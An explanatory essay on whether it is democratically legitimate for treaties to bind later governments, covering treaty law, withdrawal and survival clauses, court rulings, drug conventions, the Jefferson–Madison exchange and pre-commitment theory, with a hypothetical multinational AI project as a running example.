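# Democratic legitimacy of binding future governments to international commitments

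## How a treaty binds later governments

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds the states that join it for as long as it lasts, even if their governments change. Governments often want this durability because a foreign partner would put little trust in a promise that could lapse at the next election. But it can be a problem for voters, who usually expect a new government to be free to undo what the old one did. A treaty can prevent this for years or decades.

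Lawyers call a decision entrenched when a government makes it harder for a later majority to reverse than it was to take. Whether voters should accept entrenchment is a question of democratic legitimacy. A decision is democratically legitimate to the extent that people's equal say in making and revising it justifies binding them to it. The question arises with trade and investment agreements, military alliances and membership of the European Union. It also arises with proposed agreements on advanced artificial intelligence, including a joint project in which several states would fund and govern its development together. Treaties differ considerably in how firmly they bind a later government, depending on legal details that seldom reach public debate.

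### From signature to obligation

According to Hathaway's *Treaties' End*, a negotiated text becomes law for a country only when that country consents to it. The main rules on consent are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), parts of which courts also apply as customary law to older treaties. Under these rules, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state without producing written authority. A signature is sometimes enough, but for more important treaties the negotiators usually provide for ratification, a later act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding, often after a vote in parliament. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

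Each state's own law determines what must happen at home before ratification, and the requirements vary widely. The United States alone has several procedures. The Treaty Clause of its Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and gives the House of Representatives no role. A congressional-executive agreement needs only simple majorities in both houses, and Hathaway reports that Congress and the president make hundreds of these a year. Presidents can sometimes join an agreement without either kind of vote. Galbraith (2017), in *From Treaties to International Commitments*, describes how Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without specific legislative approval, because he could not have obtained it. Hathaway compared nearly every state in the world and found that most other countries make international law by the same procedure as domestic law.

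Foreign partners need not consider how a state approved a treaty domestically. A treaty that parliament approves by one vote binds the state as firmly as one it approves unanimously. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention makes a narrow exception for consent that violated the state's own law, but only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Treaties can therefore entrench commitments. In most countries an ordinary majority is enough to enter a treaty, but once the state is in, even a much larger majority may have no lawful way to leave early.

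A treaty still binds after a change of government because the party to it is the state, and a state outlives its governments. William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, applied this principle as arbitrator in the *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), a dispute between Great Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, had overthrown the president in 1917 and ruled until 1919. The next government passed a law voiding his contracts and some of his currency, and Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company. Taft relied on the jurist John Bassett Moore, who had written that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". The two claims largely failed on their own facts, but the general rule still stood, and it covered even commitments made by a usurper. A commissioner named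 Findlay made the same distinction between a state and its government in a claim against Venezuela. The United Nations reprints both decisions among its arbitral awards.

In addition to state continuity, the Vienna Convention's rule that treaties must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*) binds later governments. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its internal law to justify a breach. A new government therefore remains bound by all its predecessor's treaties, and it cannot answer another state's complaint by citing its election victory, a new statute or its own constitution.

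### When the treaty has no exit clause

Most treaties allow withdrawal, usually after a notice period. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If a treaty has no provision on leaving, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. International practice is very cautious about recognizing an implied right. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, the UN Secretary-General and the Human Rights Committee both said it could not.

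A state can end a treaty on some grounds regardless of its text, including a serious breach by another party or the permanent loss of an object needed to perform the treaty, such as an island that has sunk or a river that has dried up. Article 62 adds a fundamental change of circumstances, the ground that sounds most promising to a new government, but its conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A lost election hardly meets that test, because everyone who signs a treaty with a democracy knows that its government will change. An earlier government can also forfeit the grounds of breach and changed circumstances for its successors, because under Article 45 a state that knew of either and went on treating the treaty as in force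 can no longer rely on it.

Hungary argued several of these grounds before the International Court of Justice in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build two linked systems of locks and power plants on the Danube as a joint investment, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. The project drew intense criticism in Hungary, which suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. In May 1992 a freely elected Hungarian government gave notice that the treaty would end six days later.

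The treaty had no termination clause, and the Court found no sign that the parties had meant to permit withdrawal from a lasting regime of joint investment and operation. Hungary could therefore end it only on the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention. Hungary first pleaded a state of necessity, but this could at most excuse non-performance until the necessity passed. Its plea of impossibility failed because nothing indispensable to performance had permanently disappeared. Hungary also pointed to profound political change, the project's declining economic value and new environmental knowledge. The Court answered that these developments had not been completely unforeseeable in 1977 and that the earlier conditions had not been an essential basis of consent. The treaty stayed in force although no free electorate had ever approved it, and the fall of the political system under which it was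 signed gave Hungary no legal ground to end it.

### Valid at home, unlawful abroad

International law governs relations between states and lets each state decide what rank a treaty has in its own courts. Domestic law can therefore leave a parliament free to pass legislation that breaches a treaty, but the state is still responsible for the breach under international law.

British courts enforce a treaty only if Parliament has passed a statute to carry it out, and a later Parliament can repeal that statute under the doctrine that no Parliament can bind its successors. American courts apply some ratified treaties directly, as part of the supreme law of the land, but give them the same rank as federal statutes, so the later of the two prevails. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that an antiterrorism statute had displaced any rights foreign prisoners on death row might have had under an older treaty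 on consular help. Germany's parliament approves treaties by federal law, and a later federal law can override them within Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court has upheld this power.

In Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland, by contrast, courts generally put treaties above statutes, so a judge can refuse to apply a new law that conflicts with an old treaty. A majority that wants a different policy has to leave the treaty, renegotiate it or change the constitutional rule. The same treaty therefore restricts a later majority more in Belgium than in the United Kingdom.

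Drug policy shows how the British type of freedom works in practice. Uruguay in 2013 and Canada in 2018 passed laws creating legal cannabis markets, although both belonged to UN conventions that require states to prohibit recreational use. The laws were valid domestically but put both states in breach of the conventions. Other parties may respond to a breach with proportionate countermeasures, and many treaties set up courts or tribunals that can award compensation. So a parliament with the last word at home can legislate against a treaty, but doing so means breaking the state's commitment and accepting the consequences. This power is also of little use where the policy depends on something other states control, such as a shared laboratory or a river.

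### What each device takes from a later majority

Governments that want a commitment to last can use several devices. They are listed here in order of strength, but only roughly, because a government can combine them and much depends on the details of each.

A treaty binds later governments most lightly when it lets a state withdraw on notice. If the notice period is one year, a new government with a four-year term that gives notice immediately is bound for only a quarter of its term. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, it must leave the whole treaty unless the text or the other parties allow otherwise. Bolivia worked within this rule by leaving the UN drug convention and rejoining it with a reservation for the traditional use of coca leaf. Withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already accrued, such as an unpaid contribution for last year. A state may revoke its notice at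 any time before it takes effect, so a long notice period gives the next electorate a chance to stay in.

A minimum term restricts later governments more than a notice period does. During the term, a majority that campaigns against the treaty and wins still cannot lawfully withdraw on its own. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded the NATO alliance, allowed no withdrawal in its first twenty years and has since required one year's notice. However, a minimum term has a known end, so opponents can plan for it.

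A survival clause keeps a treaty's obligations in force for years after a state lawfully withdraws. Such clauses are common in investment treaties and usually last ten to fifteen years, though the Energy Charter Treaty's lasts twenty. They typically protect investments that already exist when the state leaves, so a new majority can stop further obligations from arising but remains bound by the old ones. If a government with a four-year term withdraws on its first day in office and the survival clause runs for ten years, the old obligations will outlast both that term and the next.

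A government can also use domestic law to make a treaty harder for later governments to leave. In July 2023 the US Senate voted 65 to 28 to stop presidents from withdrawing from NATO on their own. Marine Corps Times' *With eyes on Trump, Senate votes to make NATO withdrawal harder* (2023) described the vote as a precaution against Donald Trump's possible return to office. Congress enacted the provision that December. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress to withdraw. The president may not spend federal money on an unauthorised withdrawal and must notify two congressional committees at least 180 days before withdrawing. The Congressional Research Service describes the provision as the first and so far only statute to forbid a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally.

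A statute that bars the president from withdrawing from a treaty without Congress's approval takes power from later presidents but leaves most of it with later Congresses. They can authorise withdrawal or repeal the statute by ordinary legislation, so the statute is weaker in law than a survival clause, which no domestic vote can remove. In practice it may last a long time, because a party can win the presidency and still lack the votes it needs in both houses. Constitutional lawyers disagree about whether Congress may restrain a president in this way.

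Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call published legal rules like these formal entrenchment, and argue that politicians often get the same result without them. One of their examples is Social Security, the American public pension programme, which an ordinary majority could repeal. It is still hard to cut, because it created millions of beneficiaries who defend it. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment. It can work by strengthening a policy's supporters or weakening its opponents, by changing who belongs to the political community, or by moving a decision to a body that opponents cannot easily influence.

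Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that holds power briefly and wants its climate policy to last. It could try for a constitutional amendment, pass a statute that claims to be unrepealable, or rewrite the election rules in its own favour. It could also set up a market in emission permits, so that firms holding valuable permits would lobby to keep the scheme, or try to push polluting industries out of the country and so out of its politics. Some of these methods raise objections in public law and others do not, although the coalition might regard them as interchangeable. Levinson and Sachs concede that the wider concept of entrenchment has a drawback, since if it includes any policy that wins itself supporters, it becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary politics. This matters for treaties because it would be unreasonable to condemn an agreement for becoming popular, yet a test based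 only on exit clauses would miss much of what keeps states in.

Sunk costs and industrial interests are constraints of this functional kind. By the time Hungary withdrew from the Danube project, the works at Gabčíkovo were nearly finished and the bypass canal was complete. The International Court of Justice noted that leaving the system idle would have meant considerable financial losses. Money already spent does not remove a later majority's legal rights, but it makes withdrawal more expensive, since the partners can claim more compensation and workers and suppliers at home have more to lose.

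Serkin, in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, describes the same process in American local government. A town council cannot pass an ordinance that later councils cannot repeal, but it can sign a long contract, sell land, borrow against future income or let a developer build. He argues that each of these shifts power from later governments to the present one. American law, however, often lets a later council get out of these commitments by breaking the contract and paying damages, or by taking property for public use with compensation. Treaty law has no general rule that lets a state end its obligations by paying compensation. Hungary had said it was willing to pay for the damage Czechoslovakia suffered, but its treaty remained in force.

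Physical and technical lock-in constrains later governments most, because the policy no longer depends on anyone's continued obedience to a rule. Oren Perez collects examples in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). A mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, promoted speed bumps, which are harder to undo than a lower speed limit. As mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg required music teaching in schools through rules that a successor could easily drop, whereas the Australian city of Orange invested in a new conservatorium. Later governments can still remove such structures, but doing so takes time and money.

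Software might bind later governments more tightly than a treaty does. Perez describes stickK, a website where users stake money on a personal goal and lose it if they, or a referee they name, report failure. He then imagines a stricter version in which sensors check performance and an irrevocable contract executes itself. The equivalent in a joint AI project might be a computing centre that runs only while every member state supplies its own digital key. Even if a parliament repealed every relevant statute, the machines would not start without all the keys. Perez therefore wants any such device to include a release mechanism, and he thinks code needs one most because courts, parliaments and civil disobedience have the least influence over it.

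### Counting the elections

One rough way to compare the formal devices is to count the elections held before the earliest date on which a new majority can be free of the treaty's obligations. If the first election comes *t* years after the treaty starts, later elections follow every *T* years, and the obligations can end after *L* years at the earliest, the count is (*L* − *t*) / *T*, rounded up, or zero if the obligations can end before the first election.

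Suppose a treaty has a ten-year minimum term followed by a twenty-year survival clause, so the earliest release is in year 30. If elections come every four years and the treaty starts just after one, seven elections pass before release, the last in year 28. If the first election came within two years of the start, eight would pass.

| Terms | Earliest release | Elections that pass |
|---|---|---|
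| One year's notice, at any time | Year 1 | 0 |
| Ten-year minimum term, with exit on its last day | Year 10 | 2 |
| Twenty-year minimum term, then one year's notice | Year 21 | 5 |
| Ten-year minimum term, then a twenty-year survival clause | Year 30 | 7 |
| No exit clause and no expiry date | None fixed | No limit |

The count measures time but not the difficulty of leaving. A treaty with a count of zero may be harder to leave than one with a count of five, if the first has led to a dam and the second only to a committee. The count also treats a survival clause that covers a few old investments the same as one that covers everything. It is useful because it shows how many times people will vote before their vote can change the commitment, which a ratification debate can easily overlook.

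A hypothetical case, used again in later sections, shows how these elements combine. Country A joins four other states in a 15-year AI project. Members can give notice of withdrawal only from year 10, and withdrawal takes effect two years after notice. Country A's parliament approves the treaty by 52 votes to 48, and the opposition promises to withdraw from it. Elections fall in years 4, 8 and 12.

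The opposition wins in year 4 after promising to leave the treaty. Its term ends in year 8, but Country A cannot give notice until year 10, so the opposition must win again to be in office then. If it does and gives notice immediately, Country A is released in year 12, eight years after the opposition's first win. If it loses in year 8 but returns in year 12 and gives notice then, Country A is released in year 14, one year before the project ends. The right to withdraw can shorten Country A's commitment by at most three years.

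If Country A ranks treaties below acts of parliament, as Britain does, its new majority can also use parliament to refuse the annual contribution from year 4, and the country's courts will uphold the refusal. The four partners would then have a claim for the missing money, and perhaps grounds to deny Country A access to the results. By then the project may also have built a computing centre in Country A, and its few thousand employees could vote against a majority that refused to pay.

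## The objection that voters never agreed

In the hypothetical 15-year AI project, Country A's parliament approved the treaty by 52 votes to 48, and the state cannot leave before year 12. A citizen who was ten then can first vote in year 8. If she supports the party that promises to leave and it wins, her country must still stay in the project for another four years, and she may well complain that nobody asked her.

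That complaint usually contains four separate claims. They rest on different premises, so a reply that defeats one may leave the others standing.

| Claim | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A decision binds people only if they agreed to it or could vote on it. | Many later voters were children, or lived elsewhere, when parliament approved the treaty. | The treaty has no democratic authority over them. |
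| Revision | A law keeps its authority only while a majority of the people living under it can change it. | A treaty prevents a majority from changing it until the state can lawfully leave. | The treaty loses its authority once a majority wants to change it and cannot. |
| Turn | The losing side has reason to accept defeat because it will have the same powers if it wins next time. | A treaty lets the winners keep their policy in force after they lose office. | The losing side has less reason to accept a treaty than an ordinary law. |
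| Scrutiny | A decision earns authority from open debate and close examination by parliament. | The executive negotiates treaties in private, and parliament examines them less closely than bills. | A treaty starts with less authority than a statute. |

If Country A's parliament had approved the treaty unanimously, nobody could make the turn claim, because no side lost the vote. A majority that changed its mind in year 5 could still make the revision claim. A treaty that any new government can leave on a month's notice gives little ground for the revision claim, but it could still face the consent claim if a minister signed it without telling parliament. The consent claim applies even to a treaty that later voters like, since they did not vote on it.

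### Jefferson's nineteen years

The classic statement of the consent claim is *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. Writing from Paris at the start of the French Revolution, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its yield without owning it outright. He reasoned that if a man could charge his land with debts that outlasted him, he could consume the income of several future generations, and the land would then belong to the dead.

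To extend the argument from one landowner to a nation, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he then used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon to calculate that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and eight months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the people who made a decision are dead, and in his view every debt, law and constitution expires with them. He called enforcing one any longer an act of "force, and not of right".

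Jefferson's 19-year limit permits more treaties than one might expect. It allows a 15-year AI project, though not a ten-year minimum term followed by a twenty-year survival clause. The same reasoning would give a longer limit today because people live longer. If adults were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80 and all died at 80, it would take 31 years for half of them to die, and a 31-year limit would allow every treaty in the previous section's table except the one with no end date. The rule doesn't help Country A's young voter, however, because Jefferson let a majority bind everyone for 19 years, including people who came of age a year after the decision. He was worried about decisions whose makers had died, but the people who made the commitment she objects to are alive and have just lost an election.

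In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a reply written in February 1790, Madison divided the acts of a society into constitutions, laws containing commitments that the legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws. A treaty fits best in the second group, and for that group he thought Jefferson's rule failed in theory as well as in practice. He argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state, and that the improvements they inherit from the dead come with an obligation. Some debts, such as those incurred to repel a conqueror, benefit the unborn as well as the living. Others mainly benefit posterity, and Madison thought the debt of the United States at the time might be one of these. His test was that the debts passed on to the living must not exceed what the dead had advanced to them, and he admitted that few of the burdens nations had actually inherited would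 pass it.

Madison's objection to letting ordinary laws expire was practical. Most property rights would expire with them, each deadline would set off a struggle over who should own what, and property would lose value as the date approached. The only solution he saw was tacit assent, the idea that people accept a law by living under it without objecting. He argued that majority rule itself depends on tacit assent. No natural law obliges a minority to obey a majority, he reasoned, so a society must first agree unanimously to decide by majorities. If newcomers could not accept that agreement tacitly, no majority vote would bind anyone who had come of age since.

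Madison's argument defeats the consent claim as a general principle, because that principle would void nearly every statute, including the electoral law, and so gives no special reason to reject treaties. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, goes further and argues that no generation could be fully self-determining, since that would require a blank slate and everyone being alive at once. There is also a regress, because a generation that left the next entirely unbound would leave it free to bind the one after.

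Madison, however, inferred tacit assent only "where no positive dissent appears", a limit that treaties reach sooner than statutes do. As long as nobody campaigns against a treaty, its supporters can fairly assume that later voters accept it. An election won on a promise to leave is positive dissent, and the supporters then need a different defence. The obvious defence of ordinary laws is that people who dislike them can vote to repeal them. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman, whose view Rose discusses, relies on this. He holds that later people are also sovereign, so the only laws that apply to them are those they affirm by leaving them in place. Rose answers that people born soon after a decision remain a minority for decades and need their elders' votes to change anything. The difficulty is more basic for treaties, because Beckman's argument assumes a power of repeal that a treaty can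 suspend. The consent claim fails, but much of its appeal seems to come from the revision claim.

### Today's minority and tomorrow's majority

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen defended majority rule partly by its effects over time. Because citizens are equal, a simple majority should decide. Any higher threshold gives extra weight to people who oppose a change. But 49 people have little reason to accept the will of 51 if they expect to lose forever. Majority rule treats them fairly because they may win later and revise the decision. If repeal needs two-thirds of the votes, a little over a third of voters can keep a law that nearly two-thirds want to end.

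The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reached a similar conclusion from the nature of public debate. Citizens have to stop and decide in order to settle practical problems, but he regarded the decision as no more than a "caesura in an ongoing discussion". The losers can go on arguing, and they have a reason to do so while the law can still change. Neither theory requires each voter to have consented to each law. Both support the revision claim, and Kelsen's supports the turn claim as well. (Jeremy Waldron, whose work on disagreement comes up in the next section, applies similar reasoning to constitutional rights.)

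Changing a treaty is usually harder than winning a two-thirds vote. By default, an amendment to a multilateral treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a government that wants release from an obligation to all its partners needs every one of them to agree. Suppose each of the AI project's five members has an 80% chance of accepting a proposed amendment, independently of the others. The amendment would pass about 94% of the time if three votes were enough, but only about 33% of the time if all five were required. With 180 members, even a 99% chance of each one accepting would give the amendment only about a 16% chance of unanimous approval.

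Real governments bargain and follow one another rather than deciding independently, but bargaining under unanimity also favours the existing text. A government that is content with the text can demand concessions in return for its consent, while one that wants change can only threaten to stop complying. Some treaties reduce the problem by letting a majority adopt revisions that bind every state except those that opt out. Others let a majority update technical details, such as a list of controlled chemicals, which helps when the facts change but does much less for voters who have come to disagree with the policy itself.

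### The German ruling on overriding treaties

Germany's Constitutional Court relied on the revision claim in a dispute about income tax. Under a 1985 treaty with Turkey, Germany exempted certain income that its residents earned there. Parliament later amended the Income Tax Act so that, whatever the treaty provided, taxpayers would get the exemption only if they showed that they had paid the foreign tax or that the other state had waived it. The Federal Finance Court considered this a breach of the treaty and argued that the constitution's commitment to international law made the breach unconstitutional. It referred the question to the Constitutional Court in 2012.

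The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) upheld the statute for two reasons. First, the rank of treaties in German law lets a later federal law displace them. Second, the judges reasoned that power in a democracy is always temporary, and that voters can make use of an election only if the new parliament may revise what the old one did. Withdrawal clauses did not change their view, because in Germany the executive decides whether to give notice and parliament cannot leave a treaty by itself. The court's press release, *Treaty overrides by national statutory law are permissible under the Constitution* (2016), noted that Judge Doris König had filed a separate opinion.

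In her dissent, König argued that a later parliament may override a treaty only if it strikes a fair balance between the importance of its policy and the duty to keep treaties, and that it should consider whether the state could have withdrawn instead. Her test would be easiest to meet where the policy is important and the state has no lawful way to leave the treaty, and hardest where the government could have given notice of withdrawal but did not.

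Kelsen would have given later majorities even less room. He argued that a constitution which grants the power to make treaties also accepts that treaties are binding, so a statute that violates a treaty also violates the constitution. One can therefore accept his account of why majorities should be able to revise their laws without accepting that they may do so by breaking a promise to another state. The German ruling also gives later voters less freedom than its language suggests, because it settles only which rule German judges apply. Germany is still obliged to Turkey to carry out the treaty, and a parliament that wants to avoid the consequences of a breach will often keep the policy the treaty requires.

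### Cannabis and the UN drug conventions

The UN drug conventions, which Uruguay and Canada broke by legalising cannabis, show how the four claims apply to a policy that many voters have turned against. The main conventions here are the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and a further convention of 1988. When Uruguay passed its law in 2013 and Canada in 2018, few voters in either country had been adults in 1961. Public opinion in Canada clearly favoured the change. Yet the states that wanted a more liberal policy proposed no amendment at the UN General Assembly's meetings on the conventions, presumably because they saw no prospect of a new consensus. Removing cannabis from a list of substances would not have been enough, because the Single Convention also names it in its articles.

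Bolivia's dispute over coca shows how much the voting rule matters. In 2009 Bolivia proposed amending the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs to lift its ban on chewing coca leaf, but more than a dozen governments objected, which was enough to block the amendment. Bolivia then left the convention and rejoined with a reservation on coca. A similar number of governments objected, but the reservation stood because blocking it required objections from a third of the parties.

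Governments also looked for flexibility in the treaty wording. Under the 1988 convention, the duty to criminalise possession for personal use is subject to each state's constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system. Some states have relied on this to defend supervised consumption rooms or the toleration of coffee shops that sell cannabis. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the conventions, disagreed, though its interpretation is not binding. A national cannabis market was too far from the text to be defended this way. Uruguay's government claimed that its policy fulfilled human rights obligations, but human rights treaties do not generally outrank the drug conventions.

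Both conventions allow withdrawal on roughly a year's notice, so by the previous section's count a new majority can leave without waiting for another election. Uruguay and Canada still stayed in. They probably feared that other governments would treat them as narco-states. Leaving would also have meant giving up the parts on trafficking that they supported and their place in future negotiations. This weakens the view that a withdrawal clause gives later voters all the revision they need, because the majority in Canada wanted to change one policy and the clause only let it reject everything.

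If Canada can defend its law by saying that the gain in responsiveness to voters outweighed the damage to international law, every other government can use the same reasoning to break rules that Canadians care about. König's test gives a mixed result. Canada could have given notice of withdrawal, which counts against the law, but the consequences of leaving were out of proportion to the one obligation in dispute. Bolivia's route would have been more respectful of the other parties, if enough of them had let a reservation on cannabis stand.

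The conventions also reach further into domestic policy than cooperation between states obviously requires. They cover a person who grows cannabis at home for his own use, whereas the UN's 2000 convention against organised crime limits its criminal provisions to transnational offences. A government can explain to voters why a neighbouring country has an interest in stopping smugglers, but it is harder to explain what that country loses when someone grows cannabis for himself. Without such an explanation, the conventions mainly protect one political side's drug policy from the other side.

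### Debts, wars and ordinary laws

Defenders of entrenchment often reply that all government binds people who had no vote. Children inherit public debt, pensions, borders and the results of wars. *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, develops this reply. It argues that no sound reason, constitutional or otherwise, forbids a legislature to pass a statute that its successors cannot repeal in the ordinary way. Legislatures already limit their successors by borrowing and signing contracts, and the paper treats an entrenched statute as one more way to do so, open to misuse like the rest. The paper also argues that the objection that a legislature may not reduce its successors' powers assumes what is in dispute, namely that successors are entitled to receive those powers undiminished.

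This reply is strong against an absolute version of the revision claim. A state that could promise nothing beyond the next election could hardly borrow to build a railway. But the examples constrain later parliaments in different ways. A war changes the circumstances a later parliament faces but leaves it to decide how to respond, while an entrenched rule removes one of its decisions. Debt is closer to a treaty, because it creates a legal duty that outlives the government that took it on. Madison's accounting is useful here. Later taxpayers who repay a loan for a bridge have the bridge, and members of the AI project would have a computing centre and its results. A treaty that only fixes a domestic policy may give later voters nothing in return except the policy they want to change.

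The revision claim holds only in a weaker form than its advocates usually give it. A treaty does not become illegitimate as soon as a majority opposes it, but its supporters owe that majority a reason for making it wait to revise the treaty. That reason must be stronger the longer the wait is and the less voters get in return.

Posner and Vermeule's examples are weaker against the turn claim. In Country A, the government that signed the treaty held office for four years, then lost the elections of years 4 and 8. Its policy could have ended soon after the first defeat if it had been an ordinary statute, but the treaty keeps it in place for at least twelve years, so one election victory has produced three terms of policy. If politicians can do this regularly, the order in which parties win elections begins to matter more than how often they win, and a government that expects to lose has a particular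 reason to sign treaties before it leaves office.

The opposition will have its own chance to make treaties on new subjects, but not on the one already covered, where the first government's treaty stands in the way. The chance is also unequal, because a party that wants a commitment can look for foreign partners who want it too, whereas a party that wants to keep the country's options open has no comparable treaty to sign. The claim that a binding treaty denies the opposition its turn therefore holds, at least where a narrow majority binds its opponents on a subject that divides them. It is much weaker when the main parties all voted for the treaty, because the next government will then probably have helped to make it.

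### Is a right to withdraw enough?

A right to withdraw would answer both the revision claim and the turn claim if a new majority could use it promptly and with tolerable consequences. Country A's right does not meet that condition because the opposition must win twice before it can give notice. A court in Bavaria has suggested that a newly elected parliament should be able to leave after about one legislative term. A later section examines this standard.

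Jefferson anticipated the argument from withdrawal. He considered the objection that a power of repeal leaves the next generation as free as an expiry date would, and answered that it "is not an equivalent" because a majority cannot always get its way fairly and without obstruction. Representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to pass various checks. These obstacles all favour whatever is already in force. With treaties, the executive may also refuse to give notice of withdrawal even when parliament wants it to, and foreign partners can make leaving unpleasant.

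Madison thought these obstacles were the lesser danger. If a law needs a fresh vote to survive, a minority that can block legislation can destroy it, and people will invest less in anything that depends on it. Scientists would likewise hesitate to move to a joint laboratory, and members to pay for it, if the arrangement could collapse every four years. But Madison was objecting to automatic expiry, and his argument does not show that a majority that actively wants to leave should have to wait. A treaty with a usable right to withdraw can stay stable through periods of indifference and still let a country leave when a majority clearly decides against it.

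### Entrenchment that nobody needs

In an opinion article for ConservativeHome, a British website for supporters of the Conservative Party, one writer argues that trying to bind later voters is self-defeating. He describes a "paradox of entrenchment". In his view, protecting a policy from normal politics is legitimate only if a consistent majority, perhaps a supermajority, supports it, but a policy with that much support is in no danger of repeal. He concludes that "entrenchment is legitimate only to the extent that it is unnecessary".

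One writer cites a Financial Times report that the European Union wanted any future British government to pay compensation if it quit a post-Brexit agreement that Keir Starmer's government was negotiating. EU diplomats called this the "Farage clause", after Nigel Farage, whose party led the polls and who said he would break the agreement. The writer thinks the negotiators were trying to insulate the deal from the likely preferences of British voters.

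The paradox depends on two premises, and both are open to question. The first is that only lasting majority support can make entrenchment legitimate. Later sections consider other possible grounds, such as what a state owes its partners. The second is that lasting support makes entrenchment useless, and this is mistaken even if the first is true. A foreign government cannot know what next decade's majority will want, so it may need a binding commitment before it will spend money on a project, even one that voters in both countries would go on supporting. Elections also decide many questions at once, and a party can win without a majority of the votes. In 2024 the Labour Party won nearly two-thirds of the seats in the House of Commons with about a third of the votes. A party can therefore take office and withdraw from a treaty although most voters want to stay in, and an obstacle to withdrawal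 could then protect the majority's preference.

The argument is more persuasive as a criticism of motives and timing. Negotiators who add a clause because they expect the next government to reject the deal can hardly claim to be protecting a settled consensus. A payment on leaving may still be fair if it covers costs that the partners incur, and it does not forbid departure. The ConservativeHome writer grants that some medium-term certainty is a proper aim of diplomacy. His objection is strongest when the payment is meant to deter, because it then works only by making the next majority's choice more expensive.

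### A bargain made by the executive

The same writer also argues that treaties now govern many domestic matters, yet in Britain receive "a fraction" of the scrutiny that a bill does. Diplomacy used to deal mostly with war and foreign affairs, he says, and before the First World War states often kept treaties secret because they had little effect on life at home. British procedure partly supports his claim about scrutiny. The government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which either house can object, but no debate or vote is required. A bill goes through several stages in each house, and members can amend it line by line.

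The claim is much less true elsewhere. In the comparison described in the previous section, Hathaway found that most countries use the same procedure for treaties as for domestic laws. Even in Britain, a treaty that requires a change in domestic law usually needs an act of Parliament. A formal vote does not remove the problem entirely, because members of parliament can generally only approve or reject a finished text, often after years of talks they did not see. Members of the governing party also know that rejecting it by then would embarrass the government and disappoint its partners.

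The scrutiny claim therefore still holds for some treaties, depending on how a government handled them. It is also the easiest of the four claims to meet, since a government can publish its negotiating aims, consult the opposition during the talks and give parliament time and a real vote. Treaties are harder to undo than statutes, so there is a good case for giving them more scrutiny. But scrutiny has to come before ratification, and it cannot satisfy people who object to the length of the commitment. Even if Country A's parliament had debated the treaty for a year before approving it by 52 votes to 48, a government with a four-year mandate would still have settled the policy for twelve years.

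## The argument that a democracy may bind itself

Anyone who defends a treaty against a majority that wants to leave must justify making that majority wait. Philosophers have mostly tried to do so by analogy with individuals. A sensible person sometimes limits her later choices because she expects to choose badly when the time comes, and a sensible people might do the same. Theorists call this pre-commitment. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, gives the example of a smoker who promises to pay her partner a small fee for every cigarette. If the analogy holds, a treaty that frustrates a later majority may still be the people's own decision, and a better one than the majority's.

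### Ulysses at the mast

The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to keep him there, however much he begs, until the ship has passed the island. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster used the story to describe imperfect rationality. A perfectly rational man would not need the ropes, but Ulysses knows his weakness in advance and plans around it.

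Political writers had made the comparison long before. Elster's later book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who observed that kings usually tell their judges to uphold the law even against the king's own commands. Judges who refuse an unlawful order are obeying the king's permanent will, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied. The economist Friedrich Hayek applied the idea to majorities, writing in a passage quoted by González-Ricoy that "only a demagogue" could call it undemocratic for a people's long-term decisions to limit its temporary majorities.

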